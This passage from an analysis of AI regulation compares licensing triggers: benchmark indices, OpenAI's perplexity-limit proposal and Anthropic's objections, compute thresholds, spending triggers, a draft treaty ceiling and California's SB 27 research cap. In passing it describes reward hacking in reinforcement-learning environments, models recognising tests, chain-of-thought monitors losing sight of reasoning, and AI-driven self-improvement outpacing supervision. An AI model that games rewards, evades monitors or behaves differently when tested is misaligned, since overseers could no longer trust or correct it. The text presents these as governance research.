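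A relative threshold would move with the leading models. One critic of the Center for AI Policy's 2023 definition favored this approach. The critic wanted the agency to consult the large laboratories, the open-source community and the public, and to be able to make emergency changes between its yearly decisions. The agency could also list well-defined, measurable capabilities that would automatically trigger regulation. A dangerous model would then stay regulated even after its competitors had moved far ahead.

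It would still be unclear which model counts as the best. Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch's index, AECI, which draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of these benchmarks are internal, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*. Machine Heart reports AECI scores of 179.4 for Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, and 186.3 for an internal model from November 2026.

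If the law covered every model within five points of the best, the threshold would depend on whether unreleased models counted. With only released models, it would be 174.4, which would cover Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 (177.4), GPT-6.2 Astra (176.4) and, narrowly, Fable 5.1 (174.6). If the internal model counted, the threshold would rise to 181.3, and all four would be exempt because of one company's unpublished progress. Counting only released models avoids this but ignores the models that are furthest ahead.

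### Expert judgment in place of a number

An agency could also let experts decide instead of relying on a benchmark score. Mowshowitz, discussing RAAIA, thought any purely technical requirements would be too easy to game. Rules strict enough to stop a determined laboratory from getting around them would have to restrict everyone much more. Expert judgment allows looser rules, but it also lets officials favor insiders and punish companies they dislike. He was uncomfortable with both options and saw no way to avoid choosing between them.

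Regulators could use benchmark scores to choose which models experts examine, then let the experts decide the outcome. RAAIA comes close to this, because a model that reaches 80% needs a permit but may well get one. A false alarm then delays the developer and adds expense but doesn't end the project. Benchmark scores seem good enough for this limited purpose if the law leaves a margin for capabilities that testing failed to elicit and requires a second test. They are much too weak to prove that a model is safe, particularly when the developer ran the tests and wanted a low score.

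### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that does without test questions. It comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen before:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tᵢ) )

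Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and p(tᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, given everything before it. Suppose a text has three tokens, to which the model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The average of the negative logarithms is about 1.39, and the perplexity is exactly 4. The model did as well, on average, as if it were choosing at random among four tokens. A lower perplexity is better. Researchers usually report the average of the negative logarithms, which they call log-perplexity, cross-entropy loss or, for a model at this stage, pretraining loss.

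Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that most other training methods use intelligence that pretraining has already produced, so progress in prediction is the key to progress in AI. He proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" that developers would commit not to cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, one possible milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Developers would also agree on common tests and ways to check each other's safety claims. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should begin.

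He considered the plan urgent because AI could help produce fundamental advances in training as soon as 2027, too quickly for monitoring to keep up, according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, immediately backed the plan. On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued more broadly for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wanted safeguards in place before each increase in capability, Constantin reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

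The proposal is a voluntary commitment, but a licensing law could use the same measure, perplexity. It summarises broad ability in one number and does not saturate as ordinary benchmarks do. It might also give warning of abilities that nobody has yet written a test for. A regulator could have the figure after pretraining and before reinforcement learning, so it would describe the actual model while there was still time to intervene.

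OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its own models as a first step. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki wrote that a model at about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expected further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed the data for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. OpenAI's unreleased November model scored 0.732. At the recent rate, the company would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four, which leaves very little time to negotiate a limit.

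A limit of 0.70 is not obviously the right one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve partly results from how it was measured. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI has admitted using only a small amount of held-out text, all from its own code.

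Comparing models from different companies is harder still, because developers split text into tokens differently and the split alone changes the result. *Perplexity of a probability distribution* points out that a developer can lower perplexity just by changing its vocabulary size. Suppose two models predict the same document equally well, each with a total loss of 900, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800. Their log-perplexities are 0.90 and about 1.13, so a limit at 1.0 would stop the first model and allow the second. Measuring loss per character instead of per token would remove this difference, though differences in training data would remain. The published figures are plainly on separate scales, since Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and GPT-6.2 Astra has one of 0.761, while their AECI scores are only three points apart.

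### Anthropic's reply

Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its own figures and complained that it had not named a concrete alternative. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published figures and named an alternative on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and praised loss as a research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be. But he thought loss had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

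Pretraining loss does not measure anything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Machine Heart gives the figures for four OpenAI models.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | AECI (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is 12 points more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their AECI scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. An internal Anthropic model from August 2026 has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but also a lower AECI score (175.8 against 177.4).

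This is decisive against a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki wrote "and other measurements" and acknowledged that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity. A limit could also slow progress without stopping it. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and estimated how their ECI scores depended on release date and the perplexity of the underlying pretrained model. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models as a whole. If the result also holds for the leading companies, a perplexity limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, and the slowdown may be smaller because developers who could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.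 His results did not depend much on whether he measured perplexity on code, web pages or other text, which weakens one criticism of OpenAI's choice of code.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could make the loss look worse with almost no downside. It could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or leave the model unfamiliar with the format of the test text. These changes need not weaken the finished model, because reinforcement learning comes afterwards. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z gives some real tokens a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite however capable it is. A regulator would notice that trick but could easily miss a small change in the learning rate, which engineers often adjust for ordinary reasons.

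Perplexity can also mislead when no one manipulates it. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that perplexity will not always select the more accurate of two models, because it also rewards confidence. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens ten times. If it gives the right token a probability of 0.51 every time, it is always right and its average loss is 0.67. A second model that gives the right token a probability of 0.99 nine times and 0.20 once makes one mistake, but its average loss is only 0.17.

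Kaplan argues that, unlike with loss, a developer that wanted a low score on a capability index would have to make its product worse or lie about it, and customers or auditors might notice either. That is a fair point about released models, but it is weaker for the models that worry Kaplan most, the unreleased ones that speed up a company's own research, because customers never see them.

The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards, and a flaw in any one environment's rewards can teach the model to pursue the reward instead of the task. As evidence that larger pretrained models turn out better, Anthropic published misalignment scores from automated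 audits of four models that went through this later training together. From smallest to largest, the models scored 3.19 (Haiku 5.5), 3.10 (Sonnet 5.5), 2.79 (Opus 5.5) and 2.67 (Fable 5.2), where lower is better. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. It covers only four models from one company, and the model with the best score, Fable 5.2, also recognised most often that it was being tested.

OpenAI has evidence for the opposite worry. It found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so chain-of-thought monitors have less to read. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat less legible. Kaplan accepts these findings but expects the monitoring models to improve along with pretraining. Neither company has shown which danger is greater, so a legislature that adopted a perplexity limit now would take a side in an unresolved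 technical dispute.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add other measures: a capability index for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and records of how much AI is speeding up AI research and how involved people remain in it. Someone has to weigh these measures against each other, so his plan relies more on judgment than Pachocki's does. It also relies on embedded evaluators, outsiders who could test unreleased models with access much like an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to admitting them.

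## Training compute as the trigger

Compute thresholds are now law in Europe and three US states, while benchmark thresholds have appeared only in draft bills. This is largely because a developer can calculate a model's training compute in advance with a single multiplication.

### Estimating the total

For a language model that uses all of its parameters on every token, the usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

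Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Predicting the token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations.

For the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters and two trillion training tokens, this gives the 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP that falls just under RAAIA's threshold of 10²⁴. With 15 trillion tokens, a model of the same size comes out well above it:

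6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The two models would cost the same to run. The only difference is that the second was trained on more tokens. Its training compute would still be below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A model of this size would reach that threshold after training on about 24 trillion tokens, and the state laws' threshold of 10²⁶ after about 240 trillion.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow a developer to use this formula or to estimate compute from its hardware. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips, their running time, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieve. In an annex, the European Commission (2025) applies it to an image generator that took 200,000 hours of chip time, on chips with a peak speed of 300 trillion operations a second.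 If the chips averaged half their peak speed, the total was about 10²³ FLOP.

The two methods should roughly agree, so a large gap between them is worth investigating. One language model in the annex has a billion parameters and took 370,000 chip-hours to train, which the Commission converts to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The token formula gives the same figure only if the developer used over 100 trillion tokens, about three times as many as for any other model listed there. Either the chips were much less busy than the Commission assumed, or they were doing something besides ordinary training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends that developers report both figures.

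A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parameters, so the formula overstates training compute if it counts them all. For a hypothetical model with 600 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active for any one token, trained on 15 trillion tokens, counting every parameter gives 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the chips perform only about 3.6 × 10²⁴. The model is therefore below the EU threshold, even though it has more than eight times as many parameters as the largest Llama 2.

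The Commission accepts any estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. A developer that honestly reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, slightly over the threshold. Outsiders' estimates are much less accurate. When a company publishes no details, Epoch AI infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores, and in tests on models with known compute its estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Regulators therefore depend on developers to report their own totals. The EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed the threshold or will pass it. Erben and colleagues think a developer usually knows one to three weeks before the main training run begins that the model will pass the threshold.

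### What the total includes

When legislators first proposed compute thresholds, pretraining used about 99% of a model's training compute, so it hardly mattered whether the thresholds counted anything else. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that by mid-2025 industry observers put the share for later stages, such as reinforcement learning, at 10% to 20% and expected it to keep growing.

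Like SB 53, the EU guidelines count these later stages. They also count the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training material produced by an AI model. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute for all 100. It may leave out the compute used for safety tests, abandoned experiments and training reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning.

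Details like these can decide whether the law applies. Suppose a larger model, with 400 billion parameters, generated five trillion of the 15 trillion tokens in the example above. Generating a token takes only about two operations per parameter, because the parameters don't have to be adjusted afterwards, so the synthetic data took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Including it raises the total from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which puts the model over the EU threshold. But the guidelines exclude the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data. On that wording, the developer could bring the same model back under the threshold by publishing the five trillion tokens.

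*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that narrow counting rules, such as ones that leave out discarded branches of a training run, would let developers omit much of their work. It proposes counting everything a project uses, apart from resources that were already open to the public and work done only to reduce risks to society. Developers would have to itemise the total. The exception for risk reduction would probably cause disputes, since the same fine-tuning can make a model safer and more useful.

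A legislature also has to decide when a modified model becomes someone else's responsibility. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the EU looks at whether the modification took more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the model trained on 15 trillion tokens, a third is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about five trillion more tokens. This threshold would exempt practically all the hobbyists who objected to CAIP's 2023 definition.

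### The thresholds compared

Most of the comparison below comes from Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, in *Beyond FLOPs*, a survey by two lawyers at the firm Cravath.

| | Threshold in FLOP | What follows above it |
|---|---|---|
| RAAIA (model bill, 2024) | 10²⁴ | registered training plan and monthly tests |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | presumption of systemic risk, with duties on testing, incidents and security |
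| US Treasury rule on investment in Chinese AI | 10²³ and 10²⁵ | notification above the first, prohibition above the second |
| US executive order of 2023 (revoked in 2025) | 10²⁶ | reports to the federal government |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | 10²⁶ | transparency duties, heavier for large developers |
| Arizona HB 4098 (proposed) | 10²⁶ and over $100 million in compute costs | duties similar to New York's |

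Some of these rules set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It was 10²³ in the 2023 order and is 10²⁴ for the Treasury's prohibition.

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn complain that neither the EU nor the US has explained why it chose its compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan find no research suggesting that models become especially dangerous at 10²⁶ operations. Supporters of SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, mostly defended that figure as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

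The number of models covered depends heavily on the threshold. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* counted at least 324 models that were probably above 10²³. Epoch's list for 10²⁵, which stops in mid-2025, has 33 models, plus another 22 that Epoch could not rule out. Only two of the 33 have estimates above 10²⁶: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶. RAAIA's threshold of 10²⁴ would cover fewer models than 10²³ and more than 10²⁵.

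These counts are old and should have grown quickly since. Epoch projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and over 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission was about to gain its enforcement powers in August 2026. Unless the unit grows, each person would have between three and nine models to oversee. A staff of that size may be able to read reports on all the models, but it could not examine licence applications for them all.

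### The case for compute

Compute is much harder to manipulate than a benchmark score or perplexity. To reduce the compute in a training run, a developer has to train the model less, which normally produces a weaker model if the training method stays the same.

A large run also needs scarce chips and a lot of electricity, so officials can find out who is attempting one. Caputo (2025) adds that scaling laws, the regular relationships researchers have found between compute and performance, let regulators predict roughly how big an advance to expect. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, consider compute the most suitable measure available for identifying models that deserve further scrutiny.

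Because compute costs money, a high threshold spares small companies. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* calls compute thresholds the best tool for reducing the burden of AI regulation. It was a response to Newsom, who asked in his SB 1047 veto message whether the law should be based on a system's actual risks instead of the computation behind it. Under his alternative, somebody would have to assess those risks, and no agency could do so for every model, so it would need an easy way to choose which ones to assess.

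Most defenders of compute thresholds see them as a trigger for further review. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, describe a compute threshold as a filter that should lead to closer scrutiny. In a licensing system, developers whose models exceeded the threshold would have to submit evidence, and the regulator would use that evidence to decide whether to grant a licence. If a harmless model is above the threshold, its developer loses time and money on an application. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is worse, because nobody examines it.

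### Models that stay under the threshold

The most obvious gap in a training-compute threshold is that it leaves out compute used after training. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which generates reasoning before it answers and does better on many tasks when it has longer to reason. A 70-billion-parameter model that writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning uses about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, none of which counts as training compute. OpenAI also released a smaller version, o1-mini, which outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it was almost certainly trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. They also note that a developer can run hundreds of small models together, and that a threshold for individual models doesn't account for what they can do as a group.

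In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) accept that extra thinking time improves results, but observe that, given the same thinking time, models with more training compute still tend to do better. This is a fair defence of using compute to rank models. It is a weaker defence of a fixed threshold, since a small model with plenty of thinking time may be able to do whatever the legislature was worried about.

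Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, creates another gap. Training a model with eight billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes only 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below every general threshold for developers in the table, even if its teacher took 3 × 10²⁶. The EU guidelines do not count the teacher's own training. New York's RAISE Act, as the governor signed it in December 2025, covered models distilled from a covered model, and the Arizona bill has the same provision. This closes the gap for developers who disclose the distillation. But a developer could collect a rival's outputs through an ordinary customer account. It might then not know the teacher's compute, and it would have good reason not to mention the teacher.

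Better model designs have a similar effect. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn cite Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as comparable models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. For the same number of parameters, the formula puts its training compute at less than a sixth of theirs. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn also worry that some developers will stop training just below a threshold to avoid regulation and release a more error-prone model.

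Dean Ball argued in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an earlier article in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that compute costs developers money even without regulation, so they will always look for ways to get the same result with less of it. Each time they succeed, a fixed threshold becomes less meaningful.

### How algorithmic progress moves the threshold

Suppose better algorithms halve the compute needed to reach a given level of ability every year. After ten years, a developer could reach that level with 1/2¹⁰, or 1/1,024, of the original compute.

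| Years after the law passes | What 10²⁴ FLOP achieves, in FLOP at the original efficiency | Compute needed to match the original 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ |
| 3 | 8 × 10²⁴ | 1.25 × 10²⁵ |
| 7 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 7.8 × 10²³ |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10²⁷ | 9.8 × 10²² |

A model just below RAAIA's threshold would have been roughly equal to Llama 2 when CAIP wrote the bill. If efficiency doubled each year, a model trained with the same compute ten years later would have an effective compute of about 10²⁷ FLOP, more than twice what xAI used for Grok-3, and its developer would still not have to register. This result depends heavily on the assumed rate. If efficiency tripled each year, it would grow about 59,000-fold in ten years, compared with about 1,000-fold if it doubled.

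Epoch's list puts Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, announced in 2023, at 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much more capable model from 2025, at 3.4 × 10²⁵. Both figures are rough, but a threshold between them would cover only the weaker model.

To keep covering every model above a fixed level of ability, a legislature would have to halve its threshold each year. To cover only the leading models, it would have to raise the threshold by a factor of about 4.6 each year, the rate at which Epoch finds that the compute used in the largest training run has grown. After three years, a threshold that started at 10²⁶ would be 1.25 × 10²⁵ under the first policy and 9.7 × 10²⁷ under the second, nearly 800 times higher. If the legislature leaves the threshold unchanged, the law covers more and more models that are far behind the leaders and misses newly dangerous small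 ones.

Erben and colleagues prefer a threshold that follows the leading models and covers roughly the 10 to 20 most advanced. This suits an agency that wants to learn what is coming, and it keeps the workload steady. It is harder to justify for a licence meant to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation, because a model that could help someone make a weapon is no safer once 20 better ones exist. Society may have built defences by then, however, which some experts give as a reason for letting thresholds rise. Lowering the threshold every year also has a practical problem, because a cut from 10²⁶ to 1.25 × 10²⁵ would bring in at least 17 more models from Epoch's 2025 list, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights are already public.

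### Who could update it

The European Commission can change the EU's threshold by a delegated act, a rule it makes under powers granted in the AI Act. Most of the pressure has been to raise it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Erben and colleagues recommended 10²⁶, with reviews twice a year. The Commission made a review one of its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). It had not committed to a change by April, when Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the existing threshold within months.

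An imperfect compute threshold is less of a problem in the EU than in most jurisdictions, because the AI Act allows exceptions in both directions. The Commission may designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk, and the developer of a model above that threshold may argue that it does not pose such a risk.

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to assess the definition of a frontier model by January 1, 2027. SB 1047 had no way to update its threshold except an adjustment for inflation. Weil and colleagues think updating is perhaps the most important part of any AI law, and expect legislators to leave it out unless someone insists. They understand why legislators hesitate. Companies want to plan, and an agency might extend its own reach or lack the expertise to choose well. They suggest reviews on a fixed schedule by a named and properly funded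 body. A purpose clause could limit any new definition to the most advanced models or to those that materially increase a stated risk.

An automatic rule would avoid relying on judgment. Erben and colleagues suggest setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. In mid-2025 that would have been 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of Grok-3's total, and would have covered six of the 25 models for which Epoch gives a figure. This rule has the same flaw as a relative benchmark threshold, because one company's enormous run would release its competitors from regulation. They also mention using the overall trend in frontier compute, which no single company could move so easily.

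### Regulating developers instead of models

Ball and Yale law professor Ramakrishnan would rather the law single out companies than models. Their sample statute covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only illustrative. They expect this trigger to need fewer updates, because the leading companies change more slowly than the leading models and generalist legislators can keep track of those companies.

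Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is closer to banking than to pharmaceuticals, because attackers keep finding new ways to manipulate a widely used model and its developer has to keep responding. Regulators can approve a pill as a product, since it does not usually become more dangerous because of something its manufacturer does after shipping it. With banks, they supervise the company, because a failure in its procedures can turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight.

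Rules for the company can cover dangers that do not come from any single model. For example, a foreign government might steal a training method and use it to build its own system, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety controls. A developer might also have one model that is a capable agent but has no information about biological weapons, and a weaker model that has this information. Each could pass a test alone but be dangerous when used with the other.

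They would also avoid the question of when a modified model counts as new. A covered developer could report at regular intervals on any important new abilities it had found in its models, and separately on any major decision likely to increase those abilities, whether it called the result a new model or an update.

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections. The first is that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries to keep each below $1 billion. They reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that such a scheme would be easy to notice among so few frontier developers. The second is that dangerous abilities might spread to companies far behind the leaders. Regulating the largest developers would then still be necessary but no longer enough, and they admit they have no very good answer for the rest.

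Training the distilled model with eight billion parameters would cost about $1 million at the chip speed and $2 hourly rent assumed in the earlier examples, so a spending trigger would miss it, just as a compute threshold does. It would also miss a company that spent $900 million on one enormous model, although any of the compute thresholds would catch that model.

Weil and colleagues took the opposite position in April 2025, three months before Ball and Ramakrishnan published. They argued that the special problems of advanced models come from the models themselves, not from their developers, who vary considerably. They therefore preferred a compute threshold to any threshold based on the developer, with tests for dangerous capabilities as a second stage.

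Spending is also hard to define. The sample statute counts research with the "express or foreseeable aim" of matching typical human reasoning across many subjects, and a large technology company could argue for years about which of its engineers were doing such research. But accountants and courts have more experience with disputes like this than with deciding whether discarded synthetic data counts as training.

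A trigger based on the company suits a licence for developers better than a licence for individual training runs. If an agency licensed developers as regulators license banks, it could supervise all of their work and revoke the licence of any that behaved recklessly. But the agency could not use a company's spending to decide which training runs to examine before they start. It would still need a forecast of each run's compute or of the model's abilities.

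The state laws already combine the two approaches, with a compute threshold for models and a revenue threshold for the developers that have the heavier duties. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would combine thresholds for computing power, computing cost, test performance, revenue and research spending, but leaves open whether a company would have to meet all of them. That choice matters more than the individual numbers. If a developer had to meet all five, it could avoid the rules by staying below whichever threshold was easiest to stay under. If meeting one were enough, the law would cover thousands of harmless models, which was the mistake in CAIP's 2023 definition.

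## Limits on the compute itself and how they would be checked

Other proposals would limit compute itself, regardless of which duties a developer has met. These limits are of three kinds. A ceiling limits the compute used in any one training run. A research cap limits the share of a company's compute that goes into building more capable AI. A pause or wait stops some kind of work for a period, such as all training of advanced models or only the use of a new model to help develop the next one.

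Most recent proposals respond to a fear of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building better AI systems until progress is too fast for people to supervise.

### A ceiling on any one training run

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains the fullest plan for a ceiling, a draft treaty by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. They want to postpone, possibly for decades, the creation of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need the coalition's approval, and inspectors would monitor them. Smaller runs would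 need neither approval nor monitoring, and people could go on using existing models.

RAAIA used the same figure only to trigger registration and monthly tests. Scher and colleagues set their ceiling low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they think setting it too high would do far more harm than setting it too low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the treaty would have prohibited it.

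To enforce the ceiling, governments would locate the world's AI chips and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip assumed in the earlier examples, a hidden site with 16 chips could evade the approval rule by reaching 10²² FLOP in about 18 days, but it would need almost five years to reach the prohibited level of 10²⁴.

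Better algorithms shrink that margin. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. To give the same protection, the 16-chip limit would have to fall at the same rate, to less than one chip after three years. A model as good as DeepSeek-R1 would fit under an unchanged ceiling after about 15 months. The draft therefore also prohibits research that would advance AI towards superintelligence, although Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, few enough for governments to check through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Inspectors would also check that approved runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

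A treaty that requires tracking researchers and government monitoring of data centres could be useful to an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues accept this but think the present course is worse, because if a company built an obedient superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control it. That comparison assumes somebody can make a superintelligence obedient, and Scher and colleagues doubt developers will manage this in time. It also leaves open how much power a government should have over researchers in the meantime.

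The draft also leaves the chips intact. A government that withdrew could quickly start a prohibited training run, whereas it might need a decade or more if the coalition had dismantled the chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues chose this milder version so that people could keep benefiting from current AI. Their plan relies on other governments noticing a violation and intervening in time, first with diplomacy and sanctions. In 2025 they thought neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to sign, so they proposed starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

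### California's cap on research

State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on December 7, 2026. It would restrict the share of a company's compute that goes into research, without limiting the size of each training run. The most detailed account is *Analyzing SB 27*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who write for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and favors slowing it down. They support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, the Secure AI Project.

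The bill covers any "very large frontier developer", defined as a company that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months, including compute and staff pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. This definition is close to the spending trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested, but adds a compute test. Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving labs but did not name them, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

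These companies would face a research cap and a deployment lag. The cap would limit the percentage of their compute they could use for frontier AI research and development, including training, experiments and AI agents that do research. The deployment lag would be a required wait before a developer could use a new model in its own AI research. During the wait, the company could train the model further, evaluate it, sell access to it or run it for safety and security. It could not use the model, or anything the model produced, to make material improvements to its architectures or training methods. The wait would start from the last change to the model's weights, so further training would restart it.

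The bill does not yet give the percentage or the length of the wait. Nobody can say how severe the law would be until the legislature sets both, because a 60% cap and a 10% cap would have very different effects.

| Date | What would begin under SB 27 |
|---|---|
| April 1, 2027 | research cap and deployment lag |
| July 2027 | the state's power to set further limits |
| October 1, 2028 | independent verification of the companies' reports |

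The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) would also have the power to restrict research compute, delay the internal use of models that automate research, and require that a minimum share of compute go to reducing risk, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Focal News reports that the office would review the cap and the wait every quarter. Before imposing a limit, it would have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Mowshowitz thinks the bill may allow a limit on how fast, or even how far, capabilities advance.

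The companies would also publish monthly reports on their models' capabilities and on how they divide their compute among research, customers and reducing risk. The reports would include surveys of staff on how much AI speeds up their work. According to newspaper accounts, outsiders would verify the reports. Lifland and colleagues point out that this verification would begin 18 months after the cap does. Until then, the regulator would have no auditing power of its own, so the state would mostly have to rely on what the companies report.

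The case for a mandatory cap is that no company wants to slow down alone. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said at the bill's launch that companies mostly neglect basic safety practices because they won't risk falling behind (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). A cap on all the leading companies would reduce that risk, at least among the companies it covers.

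### What a cap would do to one company

Suppose a company has a million identical chips. The division of its compute below comes from an example in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026). Larsen is the former chief executive of CAIP who defended its 2023 definition.

| Use | Chips with no cap | Chips with a 20% cap |
|---|---|---|
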